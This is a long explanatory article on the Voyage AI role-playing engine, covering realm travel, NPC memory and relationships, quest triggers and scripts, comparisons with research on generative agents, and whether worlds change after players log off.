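In travel between realms, a documented problem occurs when code acts on incomplete output from a model. Suppose Pennick Cove's creator adds a second realm, the aliens' home world, which players reach through the craft on the seabed. The player types, "I go through the gate to the Salt Plain." The engine recognises this as travel, and a model fills in the destination in a structured form. By default, the form omits the realm when the destination is outside the player's current realm, so the journey may fail or the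 engine may silently choose the wrong realm.

A wrong realm can be hard to spot from the stored position. Each realm has its own map grid, so a region of Cornwall and a region of the alien world can have the same coordinates.

VoyageWiki recommends using two fixes together. The creator first adds an instruction telling the model to include the realm whenever the player travels to a different one. The instruction lists the exact names of the realms and the regions where travellers arrive, so that the model doesn't invent any. The wiki's contributors write parts of the instruction in capitals, such as "MUST" and "Do NOT", because the model often ignores gentler wording.

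Since the model may still leave out the realm, the creator also adds a trigger called `realm_sync`, which runs a short script every turn. The script reads the party's region, identifies the realm from the start of the region's name, and corrects the stored realm if it differs. In Pennick Cove, this would work if every region of the alien world had a name beginning with "Salt" and no region of Cornwall did.

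For a fixed gateway, the creator can use triggers to move the party instead. One trigger fires when the player makes the gesture that opens the gate, and another moves everyone on the next turn. A model has to check for the gesture, because searching the player's action for certain words doesn't work here. The contributors warn that parts of the old and new places may briefly appear together.

The background repair runs after the Narrator has finished, so one scene may still take place in the wrong world. The repair also relies on the stored region being right. If the engine has wrongly sent the party to a region of Cornwall, the region and the realm match, so the script leaves the party there.

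## How characters remember and act

An NPC can hold a grudge only if the engine stores what the player did, retrieves it when they next meet, and passes it to the model that decides how the NPC behaves. Latitude promises characters who remember past dealings "with clarity and across sessions". Most of the public detail about this comes from VoyageWiki and the reference files of World Puppeteer, the Claude Code setup for building worlds. These sources omit some steps and disagree about others.

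### What the engine stores about each character

Suppose on turn 90, a player in Pennick Cove asks who sells rope, and the Narrator invents Loveday Pascoe, who runs a net store on the quay. Her completed record might look like the one below. The fields come from World Puppeteer's *NPCs Reference*, and the entries are hypothetical.

| Field | What it holds | Loveday's entry |
|---|---|---|
| `basicInfo` | What people can see or commonly know | Sells rope and twine from a shed on the quay |
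| `hiddenInfo` | What the player has yet to discover | Keeps brandy under the floor for the smugglers |
| `personality` | Short descriptions of behaviour | Counts the change twice |
| `faction` | The organisation she belongs to | The smuggling ring |
| `currentLocation`, `currentArea` | Where she is | Pennick Cove, Harbour |
| `level`, `tier` | How strong she is | 2, average |
| `known` | Whether she appears in the player's journal | Yes |
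| `relationship` | A number | 0 |
| `lastSeenTick` | The turn on which the party last saw her | 90 |

The engine starts every NPC's `relationship` at 0, even if the creator has entered another value. A creator who wants the chief customs officer to hate the player from the first turn has to write that in the prose fields. The number also doesn't record why an NPC feels a certain way. Each NPC has only one `relationship` value, so it probably can't reflect that only one of two friends playing in the same world has wronged Loveday.

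If a creator doesn't set an NPC's level, the engine picks level 1 or 2 at random, according to World Puppeteer. According to VoyageWiki's *NPCs*, it instead picks a level near the party's average, within the limits for that place, when the NPC first becomes visible. A villain whose level the creator forgot to set would then still be a challenge for the party.

It is also unclear how much of the record the Narrator receives. VoyageWiki describes `hiddenInfo` as information available to the Narrator but not the player, but a note in the same article suggests that it may go only to the tasks that choose combat actions and fill in records. In that case, the brandy under Loveday's floor would affect the story only when one of those tasks used it.

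### How an invented character gets a record

Two model tasks turn Loveday from a name in the story into a record. The first, New NPC, writes a short initial version and runs only for characters the model improvises. VoyageWiki's sample instructions call for a specific occupation, an origin, a rank, one habit and one short-term goal. Its contributors warn that without naming rules, the engine produces names that don't fit the culture.

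The second task, NPC Details, adds the hidden information, personality, abilities, faction and portrait. VoyageWiki describes the task in one place as covering only characters the model created, and in another as covering every NPC on first appearance. In World Puppeteer's account, the task runs when a record is labelled `basic` and flagged for more detail. Characters written by the creator are labelled `detailed` by default, so the task normally skips them, which helps reconcile the two descriptions.

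NPC Details runs in the background, so Loveday may speak before she has a personality. World Puppeteer lists her public description as the task's input but doesn't mention her earlier dialogue, so the model could make her quiet even if she was chatty on the quay. For a character from a quest, the task also receives the quest's design notes.

Important characters also get a randomly chosen author seed, a short set of directions for describing a character in a particular style. Most of the default seeds are named after fantasy or science-fiction novelists. According to VoyageWiki's *NPC Author Seeds*, the engine picks a seed each time NPC Details runs for a character of strong tier or above. It also picks a character archetype, a template of drives, traits, morals and ways of relating to people.

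World Puppeteer's *Archetypes Reference* lists 19 default seeds and 22 default archetypes, which make 418 combinations. Characters from the Terry Pratchett seed should have common sense and joke their way to deeper truths, while those from the Joe Abercrombie seed should have scars, limps and excuses for bad behaviour. The archetype could matter more than the seed to whether a character holds a grudge, since an Avenger never forgets a wrong and an Innocent trusts everyone. If each archetype is equally likely, there is about a 53% chance that at least two of six major characters share one.

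Seeds shape only the written record, and the Narrator never receives them. Loveday wouldn't get one, because she is average tier. VoyageWiki's sample instructions make most improvised characters weak or average, so in worlds that follow them, the people a player meets by chance usually lack the variety that seeds add. Their personalities depend on the creator's general instructions. The contributors say that without a list of banned types, the model tends to produce anxious characters who are fussy about procedure.

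### The tasks that run during play

Once Loveday has a record, three more tasks affect what she does and what the game remembers about her. VoyageWiki and World Puppeteer together suggest this division of work:

| Task | When it runs | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New NPC | When the model improvises a character | The setting and the creator's rules | A short first record |
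| NPC Details | At a character's first meaningful appearance, if the record is incomplete | The public description and any quest notes | Hidden information, personality, abilities and faction |
| NPC Intents | When the model chooses NPCs' goals for a turn | The recent story and the NPCs' records | What each NPC tries to do |
| NPC Updates | When an NPC's situation changes | The recent story and the existing record | Health, status, descriptions and relationship |
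| Story Memory | Not documented | Recent and past story text | Summaries |

An NPC intent is something a character tries to do, such as hiding a ledger or swinging an oar, and is separate from the intent that the classifier assigns to a player's action. In combat, trivial and weak NPCs get one intent per turn, while bosses get two or three. Each turn, the engine gives the model about three randomly chosen abilities from the NPC's list, so fights don't become repetitive.

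NPCs have no skills to test, so the engine uses fixed odds for their attacks: 10% critical successes, 20% great, 40% ordinary and 30% basic. All four are successes, so an NPC's attack can fail only if the player defends against it.

Outside combat, the creator's instructions largely determine who acts. VoyageWiki's sample instructions give an intent to any NPC dealing directly with the player. Every other NPC needs a reason to act immediately, a connection to the scene, and an action that would change it. World Puppeteer's *ai-instructions* adds that an NPC can't react to something they couldn't perceive, such as a whisper in another room. The contributors recommend strict rules because the model otherwise has too many bystanders join in.

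NPC Updates then changes the stored facts. It is supposed to run when an NPC's state changes, but neither source explains how the engine detects the change.

Story Memory condenses the game's events. World Puppeteer's instructions refer to two blocks of text that the Narrator receives, one with the recent story and one summarising the past. Creators can tell the summarising model what to preserve, such as who is related to whom or which relationships are secret. VoyageWiki recommends listing whatever would be jarring for an NPC to forget.

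The engine also retrieves separate memories with the semantic search it uses for world lore. To compare a memory with the current scene, it converts each into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. According to World Puppeteer's *World Lore Reference*, lore entries also become memories, dated turn 0. The engine filters memories of NPCs and locations by the party's current region, but doesn't filter lore this way.

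Neither source explains what writes the NPC memories, how long they are, or whether they record events from the NPC's point of view.

### One betrayal, followed to the next meeting

By turn 212, Loveday and the player are allies. The player points at her shed and tells a customs officer to look under the floor. Loveday is present and can see this happen, so she should get an intent, perhaps to shout a warning to the smugglers. The Narrator writes the raid.

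NPC Updates should then record the damage to the friendship. VoyageWiki's sample instructions use a six-level scale: hostile, wary, neutral, friendly, allied and sworn. A relationship normally moves one level at a time, but a betrayal can move it two. Loveday would therefore drop from allied to neutral. That is a mild response to being handed over to customs, but a creator can write a harsher rule. No documentation explains how the engine converts these words into the stored number.

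The reason for the change has to be recorded separately from the number. The updating model can add to Loveday's hidden information that the player informed on her, but the sample rules for relationships don't require this. If the model changes only the number, the reason remains only in the story text, its summaries and any separate memory of the event.

The player returns on turn 600. The raid is no longer in the recent story, and the summary now has to cover hundreds of turns. "Customs officers raided the net store" would be accurate but would leave out the informer. If Loveday has moved to another region, the filter might also exclude a memory formed on the Lizard Coast, depending on whether the engine files the memory under the place where it happened or the place where she now lives.

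Loveday's record might also have changed. VoyageWiki warns that the engine may reset the details of a `basic` NPC whom the player has not met for a long time. Once NPC Details runs, it also writes a new label, presumably `detailed`, which should protect her. World Puppeteer mentions a cleanup that doesn't affect NPCs until the party first sees them, but it doesn't specify how long an NPC must be absent before being removed.

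If the engine keeps both the number and the reason, Loveday can refuse to sell the player any rope and explain why. If it keeps only the number, she may be cold without explanation, or the model may invent a reason. If it keeps only the reason, she might describe the raid while treating the player as a dear friend. If it loses both, she may treat the player like any other customer.

A character with a complete memory might still not act on it. VoyageWiki's sample instructions require every intent to connect to the recent story and calm scenes to stay calm. These rules stop NPCs from inventing crises, but they could also stop an NPC from acting on a grudge from 388 turns ago unless the summary or the player brings it up.

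A player who notices the mistake can ask the Narrator about it in the separate chat, where one tool retrieves story text that no longer fits in the context and another edits an NPC. A creator can also prepare for betrayals with a trigger that changes a stored score. In VoyageWiki's example for factions, a major event moves a faction's standing by 12 to 15 points, and a standing below −9 is hostile, so informing on Loveday could turn the smuggling ring from neutral to hostile in one step. The score persists as the story grows, but the Narrator still has to follow the resulting instruction to treat the player as an enemy.

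### How autonomous the characters are

Walton says in Latitude's release that Voyage turns NPCs into "autonomous agents with memory, logic, and consequence". The documented design supports a limited version of that claim. An NPC who is present can act even if the player hasn't spoken to them, and the model can use the motives in the NPC's record to decide what they do. For example, a smuggler might slip out of the chapel when a customs officer enters, even if the player is reading the names on the wall.

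It is less clear what characters do away from the player. NPC Intents chooses goals for a turn, and the sample rules restrict it to characters who are present and aware. The documented record has no field for a plan or a daily routine. If Loveday wants to find out who informed on her, neither reference indicates that she would go from house to house while the player is in Truro.

VoyageWiki's sample instructions for the Narrator include a rule that NPCs pursue their own goals between scenes, but this is a rule for writing the story. When the player returns, the Narrator can write, perhaps convincingly, that Loveday spent the month questioning her neighbours, but the model would have made that up at that moment. The neighbours would have no record of those conversations unless a later update added one.

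A creator can make some events happen in the background. A trigger can run every turn, so a script could count the days until Loveday identifies the informer, wherever the player is. Loveday would be following the creator's schedule rather than making a decision.

VoyageWiki mentions some tasks that creators can't edit, so Latitude may also have an internal task for absent characters that neither reference describes. For now, the documentation supports the claim that characters act on their own within a scene, but not the claim that they act independently elsewhere. Showing that they stay active after everyone has logged off would require still more evidence.

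### Generative Agents, an earlier design

*Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment in which characters do act away from a player. The researchers put 25 characters in a small simulated town and used a language model to run their lives. The characters planned their days, talked to one another and changed their plans in response to what they saw.

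Each had a memory stream, a dated list of everything they had observed, written in ordinary language. Since the whole list would not fit in the model's context window, the software scored each memory and supplied the highest-ranking ones:

```text
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last recalled it. A language model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happens, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally.

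Suppose Loveday had this kind of memory, and the player asked her what rope costs. The importance and relevance values here are hypothetical.

| Loveday's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player bought rope, 24 hours ago | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| The player informed on her, 300 hours ago | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.42 |
| The player talked about the gulls, 24 hours ago | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

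The betrayal ranks second, so it would reach the model if there were room for two memories. If the software ranked memories by relevance alone, it would come last. World Puppeteer describes Voyage's retrieval as a ranking by similarity. The engine stores the turn on which it last used each memory, but neither reference shows that this affects the ranking, and the documented memory format has no importance score. A character might therefore be less likely to recall an old wrong when the player opens with small talk.

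The 2023 system also had a process called reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model generated questions raised by those events and wrote general conclusions, which were stored in the memory stream alongside the observations. After a few bad experiences, Loveday might conclude that friendly strangers are usually after something. Voyage's summaries also condense events, but neither reference describes a step in which NPCs draw their own conclusions.

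To find out which parts mattered, the researchers interviewed the characters after two days of game time, with some or all of the components switched off. They also had human crowdworkers answer in character. One hundred evaluators ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings similar to those in chess:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
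| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Each component made the characters more believable to the evaluators, though believability is different from accuracy. The characters sometimes failed to retrieve a relevant memory or embellished what they knew. The crowdworkers were not professional writers, so the evaluation doesn't show that the system outperformed skilled human role-players.

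The town is a useful standard for the word "autonomous". The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days, the characters spread the news through conversation until 13 of the 25 knew, and five of the 12 she invited turned up. No player had to be present. Simulating those two days cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Prices have fallen a great deal since, but running only the characters in the player's scene is still cheaper.

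### Later work on character memory

In 2025, players of Fables, another AI role-playing game, complained that NPCs they had talked to forgot them by the time they came back from doing something else, according to Fables' *Patch Notes 25.41* (2025). Fables had replaced its character memory with a more general system for managing context, and it decided to bring character memory back. It now tags every memory with the characters who should have it, and players can see what each character remembers. With such tags, Loveday could remember the raid while a fisherman who was at sea would know nothing about it.

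*Mem0* (Chhikara et al., 2025) measured how much accuracy a system loses by relying on selected memories. The software extracts facts from a conversation, compares each with similar stored facts, then adds, updates or deletes an entry. It was tested on ten conversations between pairs of invented people, averaging about 26,000 tokens each. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the system answered about 67% of questions correctly using fewer than 2,000 tokens of memories per question. The same model answered about 73% correctly when given the whole conversation.

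That is a modest loss for a large saving. But the test uses direct questions about the past, while a player who returns to Pennick Cove may only ask for rope. The model then has to identify the betrayal as relevant without being asked about it.

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) treats the simulation of a game world as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who must act while seeing only part of the true situation. Loveday would be in that position if the player had secretly informed on her. The world state would include the player's guilt, but she would know only that customs officers had gone straight to the right floorboard. VoyageWiki and World Puppeteer document no separate record of what each NPC knows, so in Voyage, keeping her from accusing the player too early appears to depend on written instructions to the models.

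## How quests begin and how much of them is written in advance

A quest is a task with a stated goal, such as finding out where a drowned man goes at night. Voyage keeps a journal of the quests a player has accepted. A language model invents some quests during play, and creators write others before anyone enters the world.

### Quests that a model invents

World Puppeteer's *Quests Reference* says that a model task called `generateNewQuests` creates quests during play, but doesn't explain what triggers the task. An event such as a villager's complaint might trigger it, or it might run periodically.

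Creators can give the model up to 5,000 characters of guidance. Under the sample guidance in VoyageWiki's *Story Overview*, quests should be practical problems, each with a named person who needs help. Players should not get scholarly errands unless they have shown an interest in them, and newcomers should not get conspiracies that threaten the whole kingdom. For Pennick Cove, a creator might request quests about missing people, spoiled catches and smuggled brandy, and forbid any mention of aliens until the player has seen one.

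The model can also link several quests into an arc, a longer story with shared stakes. The engine records each quest's place in its arc and how far the arc had escalated when the quest began. VoyageWiki's contributors consider a rule about when to start an arc the most valuable thing to put in the guidance, because without one the model chooses arbitrarily.

In their sample, most quests take 3 to 10 turns and most arcs contain three to five quests, so an arc would last between 9 and 50 turns. They warn against much longer arcs because players lose track and the model "loses the thread". That is short compared with the thousands of turns over which Latitude says the engine tracks consequences.

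A creator who wants more control over the opening can fill in `firstQuest`, a text field in the story start. The model generates the first quest from the creator's idea and fills in the details.

### Quests that a creator writes

Suppose Pennick Cove's creator wants a quest about Tamsin Rowe, whose husband Jacob drowned and then came home. The main fields might look like this:

| Field | Purpose | Entry |
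|---|---|---|
| `questSource` | Who or what the quest comes from | Tamsin Rowe |
| `questStatement` | The situation behind it | Jacob Rowe drowned nine days ago. He is home again, but he never eats, and he goes out every night. |
| `mainObjective` | The goal in the journal | Follow Jacob Rowe at night |
| `completionCondition` | What counts as finished | The player has seen Jacob Rowe walk into the sea |
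| `questDesignBrief` | Private notes for the model | Tamsin is more afraid of losing him again than of what he is |
| `detailType` | Whether the place already exists | `detailed` |
| `questLocation` | Where it happens | Pennick Cove |

A `detailed` quest uses a location the creator has already made. For a `basic` quest, the creator only indicates roughly where it should happen, anywhere from the player's current area to somewhere far away, and a model fills in the place. World Puppeteer's *Quests* recommends `detailed` for handcrafted stories and `basic` for more improvised ones. VoyageWiki's *Quests (Advanced)* says that quests that need a new location can fail when the player accepts them, so it suggests setting `basic` quests in the player's current area.

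Every creator-written quest starts hidden and becomes available when a trigger offers it or the chosen story start lists it. *Quests* recommends listing opening quests in the story start, but VoyageWiki tells creators to leave that list empty because the quests on it appear before the player has met anyone.

When a quest becomes available, a prompt appears after the turn ends, and the player clicks to accept or reject it. Typing "I'll follow him tonight" doesn't accept the quest. The offer expires after three turns, or sooner if the party leaves the location or the quest giver dies, is incapacitated or is no longer nearby. A player who tells Tamsin they need to think about it and sails to Truro loses the offer. Neither reference explains whether a later trigger can revive it.

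After the player accepts a quest, software first checks the party's stored position against the required location and, for some quests, a particular area within it. A model then judges whether the player has met the objective. For a `detailed` quest, the engine automatically turns the `completionCondition` into a trigger, and a model checks the story against it. If the Narrator writes that Jacob "vanished at the water's edge", the model might count the quest as complete or leave it open until the story says he has entered the sea.

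The engine never makes this trigger for a `basic` quest, so its creator has to write one. Players can also abandon an accepted quest.

It is less clear how generated quests end. World Puppeteer's guide says that a quest's design brief steers "trigger generation", which suggests that a model writes some of the triggers.

### What triggers can check and change

A trigger has conditions and effects, and every condition must be true before the effects apply. Software checks mechanical conditions against stored facts or exact text. A language model judges semantic conditions, which the creator writes in plain language.

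| Condition | Kind | Example in Pennick Cove |
|---|---|---|
| Party's realm, region, location or area | Mechanical | The party is in the Chapel |
| Number of turns played | Mechanical | At least 50 turns have passed |
| Level, resource or trait | Mechanical | A character has the Smuggler trait |
| Completed quests | Mechanical | The party has finished "The Drowned Husband" |
| Whether the party knows a person, place or faction | Mechanical | The party has discovered the smuggling ring |
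| Words in the latest scene or action | Mechanical | The scene contains "Tamsin" |
| A stored value | Mechanical | The village's trust in the player is at least 3 |
| Meaning of the recent story | Semantic | The player has shown mercy to a false fisherman |
| Meaning of the player's action | Semantic | The player rings the chapel bell |

Effects can offer a quest, mark its objective as complete, move the party, change health or another resource, add or remove a trait, and reveal a person or place. They can also give the Narrator an instruction or store a value for other triggers to read. A stored true-or-false value, called a flag, can record that something has happened, and a stored number can work as a counter.

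In multiplayer, a condition about level, resources or traits is true if any party member meets it, but the corresponding effects apply to everyone. If one player's health falls below 20 and a trigger restores 15 points in response, the whole party gets 15.

Most triggers fire only once, but a recurring trigger can fire on every turn when its conditions are true. According to World Puppeteer's *Triggers Reference*, the engine first removes one-time triggers that have already fired, then checks mechanical conditions, and then uses a model to check semantic ones. This order saves money because software can rule out many triggers without a model call, which is also why VoyageWiki recommends mechanical conditions wherever they work.

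These are the main limits:

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Triggers with only mechanical conditions | 500 |
| Triggers with a semantic condition | 200 |
| Conditions in one trigger | 5 |
| Effects in one trigger | 5 |
| A question for the model or an instruction to the Narrator | 1,000 characters |
| One trigger, including any script | 10,000 characters |
| Running time for scripts | 500 milliseconds per phase |

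The 200-trigger limit may matter most for worlds with many written quests. A `detailed` quest often needs one semantic trigger to offer it and another to complete it. The references don't specify whether completion triggers created by the engine count toward the limit. If they do, a world could hold about 100 such quests.

### Adding code to a trigger

A trigger can also run a short JavaScript script after its conditions pass and before its effects apply. The script can read the world state, store values, and change or cancel the trigger's effects. It can also rewrite other triggers, with the changes taking effect from the next turn. VoyageWiki's *Scripting Patterns* suggests using scripts to run a calendar, for example.

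A trigger's conditions must all be true, so one use of scripts is to handle cases where meeting any one of several requirements should be enough. For example, a customs house might admit either a customs officer or anyone who has completed a quest called "The Forged Warrant". A script can check for both and cancel the trigger's effects if the player meets neither requirement.

If that script crashes, however, the engine applies the trigger's effects anyway, so the guard lets everybody in. The same thing happens if other scripts in the same phase have already used up the 500 milliseconds they all share. A safer design leaves the effects empty and has the script add them when the player qualifies, so the door stays shut if the script fails.

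World Puppeteer's *Trigger Scripts Reference* says that any values a script stored before crashing also remain, but VoyageWiki says the engine discards them. Creators therefore can't count on a failed script leaving the stored record unchanged.

### Starting a quest when the player finds it

If a trigger offers Tamsin's quest as soon as the party reaches Pennick Cove, the player gets a prompt about her husband before meeting her. VoyageWiki's contributors recommend using two triggers instead. The first notes the arrival and sets the scene, and the second offers the quest once a model judges that the player has come across it. Here is a hypothetical version for Pennick Cove:

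```json
{
  "start_pennick_cove": {
    "name": "start_pennick_cove",
    "recurring": false,
    "conditions": [
      { "type": "party-location", "operator": "equals", "value": "Pennick Cove" },
      { "type": "game-tick", "operator": "greaterThan", "value": 0 }
    ],
    "effects": [
      { "type": "story", "instruction": "The nets hang dry. A lamp burns in a cottage above the chapel." },
      { "type": "write-boolean", "key": "reached_cove", "operator": "set", "value": true }
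    ]
  },
  "discover_drowned_husband": {
    "name": "discover_drowned_husband",
    "recurring": false,
    "conditions": [
      { "type": "read-boolean", "key": "reached_cove", "operator": "equals", "value": true },
      { "type": "story", "query": "Tamsin Rowe has told the player that her drowned husband came home, and has asked for help" }
    ],
    "effects": [
      { "type": "quest-init", "operator": "set", "value": "The Drowned Husband" }
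    ]
  }
}
```

Suppose the game opens in the harbour. After the first turn, the arrival trigger sets the flag `reached_cove` and gives the Narrator information about the lamp, which can appear in the next scene. The trigger runs only after turn 0 because the engine writes the opening scene before applying that turn's triggers.

On turn 5, the player climbs to the cottage, and Tamsin explains what has happened and asks for help. After the Narrator finishes the scene, software finds the flag and a model compares the story with the query. If the model judges the query true, the quest becomes available and the prompt appears. The player has until turn 8 to accept.

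The contributors also recommend adding an instruction to the Narrator whenever a trigger offers a quest, so the story explains why the prompt appeared. But an instruction from this trigger would affect only the next scene, so the prompt could arrive before the explanation. Requiring Tamsin to ask for help first gives the player the explanation before the prompt.

She should also live some distance from where the game starts. VoyageWiki advises keeping named characters out of the opening area and the areas that connect directly to it, so that they don't turn up in the first scene. The chapel is next to the harbour, so Tamsin needs a cottage beyond the chapel.

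### How a vague query goes wrong

Now suppose the creator writes a looser query: "The player has learned that something is wrong in Pennick Cove." The two versions could lead to quite different results:

| What has happened in the story | Vague query | Specific query |
|---|---|---|
| The Narrator describes the dry nets | True | False |
| A fisherman says Tamsin no longer comes to chapel | True | False |
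| Tamsin says her husband came home and asks for help | True | True |

With the vague query, the quest could start on turn 2 because the arrival trigger told the Narrator to mention the nets. The prompt would then reveal that Jacob has returned, spoiling the mystery. The player might also lose the quest. Tamsin isn't nearby, which may make the offer expire immediately, and the discovery trigger has already fired, so it won't offer the quest again.

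VoyageWiki's sample query has a milder version of this fault. It starts a quest about missing documents if the player has spoken with an archivist *or* heard about the documents, so asking the archivist for directions is enough to start the quest.

A query can also be too narrow. If the player reads Jacob's name among the dead in the chapel and then meets him on the quay, they have found the mystery without Tamsin, but the specific query remains false. The creator could write a second query for this route. They could also require the latest scene to contain the word "Jacob". Software checks for the word before the model evaluates anything else.

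The engine evaluates only a few semantic triggers each turn. In a world with many, Tamsin's may not be evaluated on the turn when she asks for help, so it can fire late even if its query is good.

### A counter for reputation

Some events should matter only once enough of them have happened. VoyageWiki's example is a renown score, which needs three triggers. In Pennick Cove, the score is the village's trust in the player. The first trigger sets it to 0 on turn 1. The second is recurring and, while the score is below 3, adds 1 whenever a model judges that the player has helped a villager. The third fires when the score reaches 3, gives the player a trait called Friend of the Cove and sends the Narrator a message that the villagers now speak openly.

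The trait can change the tone of conversations, and if it includes a persuasion bonus, the engine also applies that bonus to later skill checks. In multiplayer, every party member gets the trait, regardless of how they treated the villagers.

There is a catch in the second trigger. Its semantic condition refers to the recent story, so a model might count the same good deed again on the following turns. VoyageWiki's example doesn't guard against this. A short script could make the trigger wait at least 10 turns between points:

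```javascript
const tick = check({ type: 'game-tick' })
if (storage.last_deed !== undefined && tick - storage.last_deed < 10) {
  skip = true
} else {
  storage.last_deed = tick
}
```

`storage.last_deed` holds the turn on which the player last earned a point, and `skip = true` cancels the new point. In the following example, the model judges the condition to be true on every turn from 20 onwards that appears in the table:

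| Turn | Event | Score without the script | Score with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The game sets up the counter | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | The player pulls a boy out of the harbour | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | His mother thanks the player | 2 | 1 |
| 22 | The villagers talk about the rescue | 3 | 1 |
| 35 | The player shares food with a hungry family | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | The player warns the village about a raid | 3 | 3 |

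Without the script, one rescue earns the whole village's trust in three turns. The script fixes this, but it also ignores a second good deed within 10 turns of the first. This is because code can count events reliably but can't distinguish a new event from an old one that the model has recognised again.

### The claim that nothing is scripted

Latitude says nothing in Voyage is scripted and adds, "No dialogue trees. No pre-planned destinies." GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* goes further and reports that Voyage has no pre-planned quests.

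The claim is reasonable if it means that players don't choose from fixed dialogue and don't have to follow one path. Even in a quest written in advance, the Narrator improvises what Tamsin says. The player can refuse her, tell the customs officers about Jacob or spend the evening fishing. A creator can also leave out written quests altogether.

Creators can write a quest's goal and ending, decide what unlocks it, and make each quest in a series depend on the one before. They can also attach scripts written in JavaScript, so the claim is false if taken literally. Latitude's own guide for creators lists articles called "Design Custom Quests" and "How to make Triggers", so this isn't just a loophole the community found.

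VoyageWiki recommends the two-trigger pattern partly because a quest that appears on arrival "makes the world feel scripted". The pattern makes the quest feel less scripted, although the creator has prepared just as much of it.

A creator can impose a fixed path, although Latitude criticises older RPGs in its release for "invisible walls" that limit what players can do. In Pennick Cove, for example, a recurring trigger could move the party back to the harbour whenever its stored location is anywhere else. The player couldn't leave, though the Narrator might explain this with fog and contrary tides.

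How much pre-written content a player encounters therefore depends on the world they choose. Latitude's release includes no figures on how many worlds use written quests or triggers.

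## What happens to the world when a player leaves

Latitude's claim that Voyage "keeps evolving even after you log off" could mean several things. Suppose a player closes the game just after customs officers have wrecked Loveday's net store in Pennick Cove.

| Possible meaning | What the player might find on returning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engine saves the world | The store is still wrecked | Latitude describes saved games and memory across sessions |
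| Other players carry on in a shared world | A friend has burned down what was left | Latitude advertises co-operative play, but doesn't explain whether a game continues without its host |
| The engine simulates the world with nobody playing | Loveday has rebuilt the store herself | None |

Latitude put the phrase in the general "About Voyage" paragraph at the end of its April release. The paragraph about the World Engine lists what the software tracks but doesn't mention activity between sessions. GamesBeat repeated the claim without explaining how it works.

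### What a saved game keeps

Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* distinguish a Save from the published world and let the player choose AI safety settings for the Save. The published world is the starting material, and a Save is one playthrough of it. If two players each start their own game in Pennick Cove, one can ruin Loveday while the other becomes her business partner.

To resume a game properly, the engine has to save everything that has changed since the start. This includes the party's position, each character's health and possessions, the state of quests, and the values that triggers have stored. It also has to record which one-time triggers have fired, or the player could receive the same quest twice.

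Time in a Save seems to pass only when somebody plays. VoyageWiki's list of trigger conditions includes the number of turns played, but not the real date or the number of hours since the last session. If a player leaves on turn 212 and returns three weeks later, these parts of the game should therefore be as they were:

| Part of the game | When it changes | After three weeks away |
|---|---|---|
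| A new quest offer | Expires after three turns | Still open |
| A dying companion | Has a three-turn countdown | Still dying |
| A stamina bar | Refills a little each turn | No fuller |
| A script counting the days until Loveday identifies the informer | Runs each turn | On the same day |

This suits people who play irregularly, because a village can't starve while they are away. It also fits the app-store description preserved by AppGoblin, in which Latitude promises that the world "changes permanently based on what you do". A saved game can preserve the consequences of a player's actions without doing anything between sessions.

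### Why the world probably stops when nobody plays

The engine checks triggers only during a turn, so even a recurring trigger can't run while nobody is playing.

The language-model tasks that VoyageWiki describes also depend on play:

| Task | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Initial Start | In the first scene of a new game |
| Action Info | When the engine resolves an action, such as an attack or an attempt at persuasion |
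| Encounters | When the engine sets up an encounter |
| Learned Abilities | When story events might justify a new ability, which on most turns they don't |
| Character Background | When a player opens a character's detailed profile |

The engine leaves a lot of work until somebody needs it. For example, the Character Background task writes Loveday's personal history and appearance only if somebody opens her profile. The sample instructions ask for six to eight sentences of personal history and three about appearance.

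There is no public evidence that Voyage simulates a world while nobody is playing. Latitude's release and store description don't mention any process that would do this. The wiki names two internal tasks, which update inventories and define new items, and neither would keep characters active while the players are away.

A game can make its world seem busy without running it while the player is away. When a player returns to some farming games, for example, the software checks how long they were gone and works out how much the crops should have grown. A Voyage creator could do something similar with time inside the story. If the player's character sleeps for a week, a script could move Loveday's investigation forward by seven days.

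A player could test Latitude's claim by noting a few characters' locations, health and relationships in a solo Save, leaving it for a week, and comparing them before taking another turn. Any change would mean that something had run while the player was away, though if nothing had changed, the engine might still catch up on the next turn. Asking the Narrator what happened wouldn't test the claim, because it can make up a convincing answer.

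Klang Games has a more ambitious goal for its society simulator SEED. According to 80 Level's *This New 24/7 Society Simulator Is Powered by Thousands of AI-Controlled NPCs*, its characters go on living, working and shaping their society after players log off. The article contrasts them with NPCs in ordinary online role-playing games, who wait for a player to start the next quest. Klang built its own system to run the AI models.

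A company might avoid running a world while players are away because of the number of model calls required. If 1,000 characters each needed one model decision every 10 minutes, the game would make 144,000 calls a day. A Voyage world that stops between turns would make none while it waits.

### Playing in a shared world

Other players are a more plausible reason for a Voyage world to change while someone is away. If four friends stopped on turn 212 and three of them played another 40 turns the next evening, the fourth would return to a village changed by their friends' decisions.

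What happens to the world depends on whether the group can open the game without the player who left, especially if that player started it. Latitude's store description and its guide to Voyage access don't cover this.

In April the store description listed a limit of four players in a co-operative game, and by August the limit was eight. Players didn't have to know each other. During the beta, guests could find open games through Latitude's Discord server.

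Voyage also has public and private servers. In online games generally, a server is a running copy of a world that players connect to. Anyone can usually join a public server, while the owner of a private one chooses who can join. Whether a server is private is separate from whether the world is private. A creator might play an unpublished world with friends, or start a private game in a world that thousands of other people also use.

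A server may stay online all day while its characters do nothing, since it might only store the world and wait for the next action. On a busy public server, somebody might be playing at almost any hour, so the world could seem to run by itself. An empty server would be a better test of Latitude's claim.

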